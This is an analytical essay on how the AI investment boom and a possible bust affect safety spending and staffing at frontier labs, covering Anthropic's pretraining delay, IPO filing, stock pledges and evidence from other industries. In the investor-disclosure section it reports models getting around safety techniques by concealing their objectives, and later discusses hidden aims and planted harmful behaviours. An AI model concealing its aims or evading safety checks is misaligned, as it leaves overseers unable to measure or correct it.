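Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

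Amodei went further in Anthropic's reply, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which he published shortly after Coxon resigned. He conceded that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

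### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months later, Amodei took a step in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. ABC News reported that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

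Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after each new frontier model finished training before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, to estimate how much such measures would slow AI. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

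| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

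The effects are small because researchers can keep working with models they already have. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. The agreement between the two groups is less reassuring than it looks because both relied on the same model. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that developers maintain these periods as AI research speeds up.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) had a different doubt, which was that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, in which case it would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway.

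The staffing change may matter more for safety work than the delay does. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier teams to alignment and related work. If frontier labs together employ 300 to 600 safety staff, as estimated earlier, 100 more would add a sixth to a third. At $500,000 to $1.5 million each, they would cost $50–150 million a year.

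A lab can expand its safety work during a race, at least when it is near the front and has just raised $81 billion. This fits the race model, in which a leader can use part of its advantage for safety without tempting the runner-up to cut corners. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that was behind might not have taken the same step.

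Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach also makes the race worse. Amodei wants to set an example that other labs will copy, and acknowledges that this works better from the lead. But staying in the lead also pushes rivals to speed up. The approach is therefore a net benefit only if Anthropic's example improves rivals' precautions more than its progress makes them rush.

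### Whether herding makes the squeeze worse

Competition alone could explain why a lab would refuse chips to a safety team or shorten its tests. Herding could add to the pressure on safety work by increasing capital spending, but probably not by much, since copying seems to explain at most a tenth of the boom.

Herding could matter more if labs copy one another's safety standards. If the first lab wrongly decided that a week of testing was enough, a cascade could spread its mistake to the others. Executives might also choose normal industry practice over a more sensible but unusual approach because normal practice would be easier to defend after an accident.

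Labs can also copy good practices. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. They would then be copying the practice on weak evidence, although this might still improve safety.

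A rival's mistake would help separate copying from competition, as in the example of Amazon's imagined spreadsheet error. A lab that had shortened its safety tests after a rival did might learn that the rival had done so by accident but would keep releasing models just as quickly. The lab would then have a reason to return to longer tests only if it had shortened them to copy the rival rather than to keep up. None of the cases from OpenAI or Anthropic allows this comparison, so the claim that labs herd on safety standards remains conjecture.

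Labs that copy one another's testing periods would benefit from seeing which tests found dangerous behaviour and how long those tests took. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling labs more about one another's capabilities makes a disaster more likely, so it may be safer for labs to publish safety test results without revealing how close they are to their next advance.

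## How the boom pays for safety work

A lab can give safety a smaller share of its budget and still spend more on it than before, because the boom increases its total budget. The boom also brings in customers who will pay for some kinds of safety work, and it has made some shareholders rich enough to fund other kinds.

### A smaller share of a bigger budget

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year, of which 4%, or $40 million, goes to safety. During the boom, its budget triples to $3 billion and the safety share halves to 2%. Safety spending still rises by 50%, to $60 million. It would fall below the original $40 million only if the share dropped below about 1.33%.

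Whether the extra $20 million makes the lab safer depends on how much safety work the growing company needs. If checking models in use costs 1% of total spending, the checks take $10 million of the first safety budget and $30 million of the second, leaving $30 million for inventing new methods in both cases. If the checks cost 2%, the money for new methods falls from $20 million to nothing, even though the lab can truthfully report a record safety budget.

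More capable models may also be harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues represent how much harder with an exponent, θ. With their two other exponents set to ½ and all spending treated as computing, a lab that started with a 10% risk of disaster would end up with a risk of about 8% if θ is 0, 11% if θ is ½ and 22% if θ is 2. Under these assumptions, the larger safety budget reduces the risk only if θ is below about 0.36, and nobody has measured θ.

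Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, so the share that goes to safety could fall by almost three quarters in a year without safety computing shrinking. Anthropic has published that share for only one week, so outsiders can't tell whether it is rising or falling.

Anthropic could afford to spend much more on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash before its initial public offering at $131 billion, at least 100 times the estimated cost of its safety computing in 2026. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, so it can't treat that cash as spare.

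### Safety that customers pay for

A business that lets an AI agent handle its payments wants one that follows instructions and resists hackers. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to large companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives a similar reason for keeping safety research inside the company instead of paying for it through a new charitable fund. The research, which includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. Its commercial value probably protects it better than charity would, since cutting the research could reduce sales, but it also gives managers a reason to favour the projects that help sales most. Both statements come from a company with a product to sell,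 and there are no published figures for how much customers pay for safety.

Safety commitments can also lose a company customers. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

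#### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave that warning in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before its first public share sale. Nolan reports that the company also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI. It wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

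Customers can't easily pay for protection against a model that hides its aims. They notice when an agent deletes the wrong files, but they won't notice hidden aims that the lab's own tests miss. Two models that behave equally well in the office will probably sell equally well, even if one is much more dangerous.

Anthropic also wrote that a catastrophic AI accident might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially even the whole insurance industry, to cover. This weakens a lab's financial reason to prevent one. If an accident had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, removing the risk would be worth $10 billion to the public. But shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion can't lose more than that, so removing the risk would be worth at most $1.5 billion to them. An insurer able to pay for all the damage would charge the company for the whole risk, but such an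 insurer may not exist.

The table gives rough judgements about which safety work sales will support.

| Safety work | Who gains most | Will sales pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making agents follow instructions | Customers | Yes |
| Protecting agents from hackers | Customers | Yes |
| Refusing to help build weapons | The public | Partly, because a scandal would hurt sales |
| Detecting hidden aims | Everyone, but perhaps years later | Partly |
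| Methods that rivals can copy | Everyone, including rivals | Very little |
| Tests that might delay a profitable model | The public | Very little |
| Campaigns to slow AI development | The public, if the campaigners are right | No |

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else. He wrote that railway manias gave investors the prospectus and that AI needs a second one. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also took the filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later it delayed training its next model anyway, so the prospectus was an imperfect guide to the company's actions.

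Anthropic can legally pay for safety work that never earns money. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). This duty sets no minimum for safety spending, however. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of its directors, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

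### What the pledges of Anthropic stock are worth

Donors can fund safety work that customers won't pay for, and Anthropic's first public share sale created many potential donors. The shares sold for $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and began trading on November 19.

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put their combined holdings at about 1.69 billion shares. About half of the staff have also joined a share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee.

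*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, Anthropic employees had pledged $23 billion in stock and the company would add $53 billion. That averages $2.30 for every dollar pledged, which implies about two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher matching rate. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its new Public Benefit Fund.

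The table applies these figures to three share prices. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Last private price (about $59) | Offering price ($83) | November 23 ($87.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 79 | 112 | 118 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 50 | 70 | 74 |
| Employees' pledges | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| Company match | 33 | 46 | 49 |
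| Total | 176 | 249 | 263 |

By December 4 the shares stood about 45% above the offering price, Fortune reported, which would raise the total to about $360 billion.

A 50% rise in Anthropic's share price could more than double the value of the fund, because the board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price. At $124.50 a share, the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion, and another 2% of the company would add about $42 billion.

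The company pays its match in stock, so other shareholders bear part of the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had to record an expense even though it paid out no cash.

Much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI safety. Since Anthropic keeps its safety research in the company, its examples of what the fund might do include large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, perhaps workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Amodei explained the founders' pledge in an essay where he worried about extreme concentration of wealth. That concern is a reason to give money away, but also to give it to poor people instead of researchers.

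### From a pledge to a grant

None of the founders has to give anything. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls their promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled how much will go to whom, or when.

They also can't sell most of their shares yet. Canelakes reports that the founders' lock-up, which bars them from selling shares after the flotation, lasts up to 365 days. It could end sooner, after the company reports its third-quarter results for 2027, and the founders may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days. Most other shareholders have to wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027. Many employees can't even give away most of their shares before the spring.

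When they can, some employees will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Donors get a tax deduction when they contribute shares, and later recommend which organisations should receive the money. The law sets no deadline for paying it out, so an employee could honour a pledge in full in 2027 and the money might still not reach any safety researcher for years.

Donors may give faster this time. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, interviewed the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks a sense of "extreme peril" should make AI donors act more urgently than earlier ones. But Soskis also pointed out that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash expects Anthropic's employees to give quickly, though he has a business interest in saying so because his company, Daffy, runs donor-advised funds for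 them.

Then donors have to choose a cause. Pollard found that charities working on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare were preparing for the same windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment to build a supply chain for many more phones. The US Treasury secretary says at least one of Anthropic's founders will donate to a government savings programme for children.

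At the offering price, the employees' pledges and the company's match come to about $66 billion. If a tenth of that goes to AI safety over ten years, safety work will get about $660 million a year, slightly more than the highest estimate of what all donors are giving in 2026. If the founders do the same, the total will be about $1.8 billion a year. If only a hundredth of the employees' money goes to safety and the founders choose other causes, the total will be $66 million a year. The share counts and prices come from documents or published estimates, but the fraction for safety and the ten-year period are conjecture.

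### Too few people to give it away

Even if the donors choose AI safety, someone has to find projects worth paying for. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and made more than $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator. At that rate, giving away $1.8 billion a year would take about 38 investigators, which could be most of the people now doing this work.

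The best evidence about whether the field is short of grantmakers or of good projects comes from the same team, which had roughly tripled in size over a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and Hazell judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. If good projects had been running out, the extra grants should have done less good per dollar, so his judgment suggests that many projects were waiting for someone to read their applications. But Hazell was judging his own organisation's work, and results at $140 million a year can't show what would happen at ten times that amount.

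A donor could hire more grantmakers in months, but training an experienced safety researcher takes years. If donations grow faster than the number of researchers, much of the money may go to higher pay for people already in the field. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

Computing could absorb a lot of money while requiring fewer people than other safety work. Independent groups often have far fewer chips than the labs' safety teams. Giving those groups $100 million for chips wouldn't require a hundred new experts, though someone would still have to decide which groups get the chips.

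Donors could also offer prizes. The Ansari X Prize promised $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed spacecraft to space twice within two weeks. By 2004, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million trying to win it. The sponsors could see who reached space, so they didn't have to pick the best engineers beforehand.

Judging whether a model has no hidden aims is much harder. A prize might work better for a narrower task, such as finding a harmful behaviour the organisers had secretly trained into a model. But researchers could get good at finding planted flaws without getting good at finding natural ones. Prizes can also fail to produce a winner, as Google's prize for landing a private spacecraft on the Moon did.

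More donors would also make safety work less dependent on a few people's judgement. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety has come from Moskovitz and Tuna, mostly through Coefficient Giving, so work that their advisers reject can struggle to survive. Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, said in July that it might grow a lot but that there was "a great deal of room for other organizations". Several hundred donors at Anthropic would bring more varied judgements, but they would all have made their money from the same company.

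### Donors who own AI shares

Suppose a donor has $10 billion of Anthropic stock and is thinking of giving $10 million to a campaign for a strict AI law. If the law would reduce the share price by 1%, the donor would lose $100 million, ten times the size of the grant. Even a donor who planned to give everything away would have $100 million less to give. This can discourage the grant without anyone threatening or bribing the donor.

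Critics fear that Anthropic money will go overwhelmingly to technical research, which labs can use, and leave groups that want to halt AI development without support. Existing rules already push funding in that direction, because American private foundations can't fund election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Anthropic has also said it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

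Anthropic's defenders can point to the $40 million the company gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The gift is good evidence that an AI company's money can support regulation, but weaker evidence that it would support a law the company opposed. Employees giving their own money are also freer than a foundation to fund political work.

Moskovitz and Tuna have dealt with part of the problem. Pollard reports that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. But the nonprofit still has more to give when Anthropic's shares rise. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would remove more of the conflict, and the flotation will make that much easier once the lock-ups end.

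Giving shares away doesn't necessarily weaken the founders' control of Anthropic. Together they hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Sataua found that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. The shares that Anthropic uses to match employees' gifts carry almost no voting rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amodei votes the shares of two charities. A charity could therefore depend on Anthropic's share price but have no say in how the company behaves.

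#### Tallinn's case for investing

Some safety donors, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, helped fund Anthropic in its early days. Critics argue that they sped up the race by helping to create another competitor. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

Tallinn defended his investment in Anthropic by saying that a world in which he had declined to invest didn't seem obviously better, though he allowed that a difference might still emerge. One critic conceded to him that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from ordinary venture investors anyway, even in the year before ChatGPT came out. Those investors would have been less likely to spend their profits on safety.

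Suppose a donor invests $100 million in a lab, and other investors would otherwise have supplied $90 million of that. The donor's investment then leaves the lab only $10 million richer. If the stake grows tenfold, the donor has $1 billion for safety work, compared with $200 million from an ordinary investment that doubled. Whether the investment was worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra $10 million did and whether the other investors would in fact have stepped in. Early money is probably the hardest to replace, because a lab at that stage has little besides its early funding to show that it will succeed.

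An investment from a respected safety donor may also reassure engineers who are deciding whether to work at a lab, and it can make the donor reluctant to criticise the lab later. Tallinn agreed that the appearance of approval was a real drawback. It had made him hesitate, and it was a big reason another potential investor had stayed out.

The critic asked Tallinn to publish any concerns about a start-up before investing in it, so that engineers would know what to watch for. Tallinn replied that he couldn't remember ever worrying that a start-up outside AI might do more harm than good. Publishing such concerns about AI companies would make an investment look less like an endorsement, but the lab would still receive the money.

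## What a bust would do to safety teams inside companies

In a bust, a lab would still have to pay for the computing it had ordered, so it might cut salaries, even on safety teams whose work it valued. Anthropic's recent filings show how severe such a shortfall could become, and economists have studied what firms in other industries cut when they run short of money.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

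By November 10, 2026, Anthropic's commitments had grown to $900.9 billion. Of this, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, far more than the company's current revenue of $68 billion a year. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

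Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years and promise a minimum payment.

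Anthropic could get out of some of its commitments. About $213.8 billion of them, nearly a quarter, depend on conditions or come with a right to terminate, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Anthropic also agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

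The short-term computing contracts that pushed Anthropic into a loss in the third quarter would be useful in a bust because the company could let them lapse. They cost $5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which was about half the quarter's computing bill and almost 30% of its revenue. If revenue had dropped by 30%, Anthropic could have offset nearly all of the lost revenue by letting the contracts lapse. But the company plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This will save money while demand is strong, but it will remove the part of the computing bill that is easiest to cut.

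For now, Anthropic has a lot of money to fall back on. It had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line, and its share sale raised another $81 billion. If revenue stays at $68 billion a year, costs other than computing stay at about $22 billion, and the company pays its commitments on schedule, the money will last until about the middle of 2030. If revenue instead falls by 30% and stays there, the money will last until about the autumn of 2029. This rough calculation ignores the payments outside the stated total and any contracts the company could cancel.

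A board would start cutting long before the money ran out, but these reserves make a sudden collapse of Anthropic's safety teams unlikely in the first year of a bust. Amodei also said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are sound, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be lower than planned. However, the forecasts could all be too high if the forecasters have badly underestimated the risk of a bust.

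### How a 30% fall becomes a 75% cut

A lab without large reserves would have to act sooner. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year and spends all of it. Computing contracts and interest take $6 billion, and the other $4 billion includes $200 million for safety staff. Revenue then falls by 30%, to $7 billion. The lab still owes $6 billion, so it has only $1 billion for everything else and must cut those costs by 75%. If the safety team takes the same cut as everyone else, its budget falls to $50 million.

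If a lab that was breaking even loses a fraction r of its revenue, and a fraction f of its costs is fixed, it has to cut its other costs by a fraction r/(1 − f). The table shows what a 30% fall in revenue does to the $200 million safety budget.

| Share of costs that is fixed | Cut in all other costs | Safety staff budget after an equal cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | $140 million |
| 40% | 50% | $100 million |
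| 60% | 75% | $50 million |
| 70% | 100% | Nothing |

In the 60% case, safety staff's share of the lab's spending falls from 2% to 0.7%, although managers treat them no worse than any other team. Their share falls because the lab still has to pay for commitments it made during the boom. With $1.5 billion in cash to spend in the first year, the lab could halve the cut, to 37.5%.

A division of a profitable company might not have to cut anything if its parent is willing to fund it. If the same lab belonged to a company making $30 billion a year in profit from advertising, the parent could cover the $3 billion shortfall with a tenth of that profit. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have parents like this, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't.

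### What firms short of money do to research

France has an unusually direct measure of which firms have trouble borrowing. When a French firm fails to pay a supplier, its bank has to report this within four business days, and other banks can see the report. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2008) used these reports to study about 13,000 firms from 1993 to 2004. It compared firms that had missed a payment in the previous year with firms that hadn't, to see how R&D's share of investment changed with sales in each group.

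Firms with good credit tended to shift towards R&D when sales fell. This makes sense because new equipment earns little in a slump, while research pays off later, when sales may have recovered. In firms with credit problems, however, R&D's share fell sharply in downturns and didn't rise by as much in upturns.

A numerical example shows how their model produces this difference. Suppose business conditions are 1.2 in good times and 0.8 in bad, each has a 70% chance of continuing, and both of the model's cost constants are 1. A firm that can borrow freely does 15% less research in bad times but cuts equipment more, so its ratio of research to equipment rises from 0.90 to 1.15. A firm that can't spend more on research than it currently earns does 31% less research, and the ratio falls to 0.80.

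In the published version of *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: Evidence from France*, Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012) found the effect only in sectors that rely heavily on outside finance or have few tangible assets. A lab that rents its chips and raises money from investors fits both descriptions. The uneven response to booms and slumps is worrying for safety research because a team that took years to build might not return when funding recovers.

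The results probably overstate how much a bust would affect a lab's researchers. The French data cover only R&D that firms recorded as an investment, which varies more than total research spending because researchers' wages are fairly steady. The typical firm in the sample had only about 30 employees. Missing a payment can also be a sign of bad management, although the results held for firms still in the sample four years later.

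Firms have good reasons to avoid cutting research, because fired researchers take their knowledge with them and are slow to replace. Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, estimated that young American firms used their cash to reduce swings in R&D by about 75% during the boom and bust in share sales from 1998 to 2002. At that rate, a firm whose R&D would otherwise have fallen by $40 million would cut it by about $10 million.

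The same thing happened in the 2008 financial crisis. Brown and Petersen found in *Which Investments Do Firms Protect?* that firms with R&D cut investment in buildings and equipment far more severely than research. They spent cash to protect research, and some let their equipment run down. Firms likely to have trouble raising money did this the most.

This is the best evidence that a lab would try to keep its researchers, and Anthropic has plenty of cash to do so. But the firms in the crisis could save money by not buying equipment, while a lab with long computing contracts has already agreed to pay for its computing. A lab might also protect its researchers in general without protecting the ones who work on safety. It would have the strongest reason to keep those whose work could restore its revenue.

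### Injuries at companies short of cash

The benefits of workplace safety, like those of AI safety, are slow to appear and hard to measure. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with companies' accounts. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference between companies), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the next year, and its rate of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work was 6.5% higher.

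Bad management, for example, could raise both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others'. The table shows how much injuries changed when cash flow changed by one standard deviation, or 14.6% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% lower after a gain | These companies may have differed in other ways |
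| 2008 credit crisis | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% higher after a loss | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Changes in oil prices | Oil producers, at their sites outside the oil business | 8.4% lower after a gain | Only 19 companies |

Each test has problems, but it is unlikely that three different tests all erred in the same direction. An older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

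Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies short of cash often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Cutting safety spending may not be good business, since a one-standard-deviation rise in injuries was associated with a 6.1% fall in company value. Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that injuries rise after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more control.

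The mechanism applies to AI better than the percentages do. A lab that has never had a catastrophe can't easily show its lenders what its safety team prevented, and a factory has the same problem with accidents. But factory accidents hurt the company's own workers, some of whom will quit or sue. A dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the lab, which could make safety easier to cut. Injury rates also can't tell us how much the companies cut safety spending, so a 10% rise in injuries doesn't imply a 10% budget cut.

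### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied airlines, where rare failures can kill hundreds of people. Using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, she tested whether an airline's profit margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next, controlling for factors such as flight length and improvements in technology. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

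The link was even stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is unlikely to exist only because well-run airlines are both safer and more profitable. It was strongest at the smaller airlines, where the same change in margin was associated with about 14–19% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear link. The accident figures were too imprecise to prove that the link varied with airline size, but the difference was clear in reports of less serious incidents.

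If AI is similar, smaller labs would be the main concern. But government inspectors also watched the large airlines in Rose's study closely, and she suggests this as one possible reason their safety depended less on profit. Large AI labs have no equivalent inspectors, so their size may protect them less.

But a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Accidents were more likely when an airline was close to its profit target. Managers who are close enough to reach a target by trimming costs may be more tempted to cut corners than managers who have already missed it by a wide margin.

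Injury data fit that explanation. The Pump Handle describes research by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, who found injury rates 12% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Anthropic is now listed and will have forecasts to meet, so a disappointing quarter could put pressure on safety work well before a bust.

### The ethics teams of 2022 and 2023

The closest precedent inside technology companies came when several laid off staff after the pandemic boom. The teams they cut mostly worked on problems such as bias and harmful product features, and few studied how to control very powerful AI. But like safety teams, they were vulnerable because they slowed products down and brought in no obvious revenue.

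Twitter is the closest example of layoffs made under real financial pressure. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 with about $13 billion of debt, which cost the company more than $1 billion a year in interest while advertisers were leaving. Musk laid off about half the staff within days. CNBC reported that only one member of the ethical AI team kept their job. Musk had also criticized how the company moderated content, so money may not have been the only reason for the layoffs.

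Microsoft was highly profitable when it closed its ethics and society team in March 2023. The news site Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. The closure was part of 10,000 layoffs, just under 5% of the company's staff. According to Platformer, an executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders badly wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased its overall spending on responsible AI work.

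Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022, a year in which its revenue fell slightly. In November 2023 it also broke up its Responsible AI team, but moved most of the members to its generative AI group. Working directly on products there might have made them more useful, or it might have left them less free to object to those products.

Ethics teams at Twitter and Microsoft lost a much larger share of their staff than the companies did overall, as we would expect from Wardlaw's account of soft claims. But journalists had little reason to report on ethics teams that survived, so the known cases probably make the risk look worse than it was. Microsoft was also increasing its AI investment at the time, so its cuts are better evidence of what happens to these teams in a race than in a bust. The cases do show that having a rich parent company doesn't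 guarantee a team's survival.

There is no clear public case of a frontier lab closing a safety team for lack of money in 2025 or 2026. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025 while its AI spending was rising, and Business Insider reported that the company was also cutting staff who reviewed products for risks because software would do more of their work. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its small mission alignment team and reassigned its members. Anthropic, by contrast, has transferred more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. All of this happened while money was plentiful, so it gives little idea of what these companies would do if money ran short.

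### Why a lab might spare its safety team

Firing a safety team wouldn't save much. If the lab in the example had dismissed its entire safety staff, it would have covered $200 million of a $3 billion shortfall. Anthropic's safety computing costs perhaps $1.7 billion a year. If its revenue stopped growing, cutting all of that would make the company's money last only about five weeks longer.

Cutting safety researchers' computing power might save nothing, because a lab that has signed a long contract pays for the chips whether or not the researchers use them. A bust could instead give those researchers more computing power. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips, of which customers use 40,000 and safety researchers use 5,000. If customers' use falls by 30%, 12,000 chips become idle. Giving half of those to the safety researchers would more than double their computing power without increasing the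 lab's contract payments.

The lab could instead use the idle chips to train a better model, or rent them out if it could find customers. It seems most likely that the safety team would have easier access to chips but fewer people to use them. That would suit automated testing better than research that depends on experienced people, though AI systems that do more of the research themselves could reduce that difference.

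A lab desperate for revenue will want to keep its customers, so it may also protect the kinds of safety work they pay for. This would do little to protect research on hidden aims in AI models.

The law requires some other safety work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's current sales. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, about what one safety researcher costs a year. Neither law requires a lab to invent better methods, so a lab could keep the people who run tests and write reports but close the team working on problems those tests miss.

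### Protecting safety work before a bust

OpenAI's 20% pledge shows the risk of vague promises to reserve computing power for safety. A better promise would define safety work, let an outside auditor check the records and name someone with the power to enforce the promise.

A lab's promise to fund safety work would have to hold when budgets shrink. A lab that reserves 6% of its research computing for safety can halve its research computing, and the safety portion with it, without breaking that promise. A fixed amount would hold up better in a bust but would soon become a tiny share of the budget in a boom. The lab could promise whichever is larger, the 6% or the amount it spent the year before. Even then, it could lay off the researchers while still reserving computing for their work, so the promise should cover salaries too.

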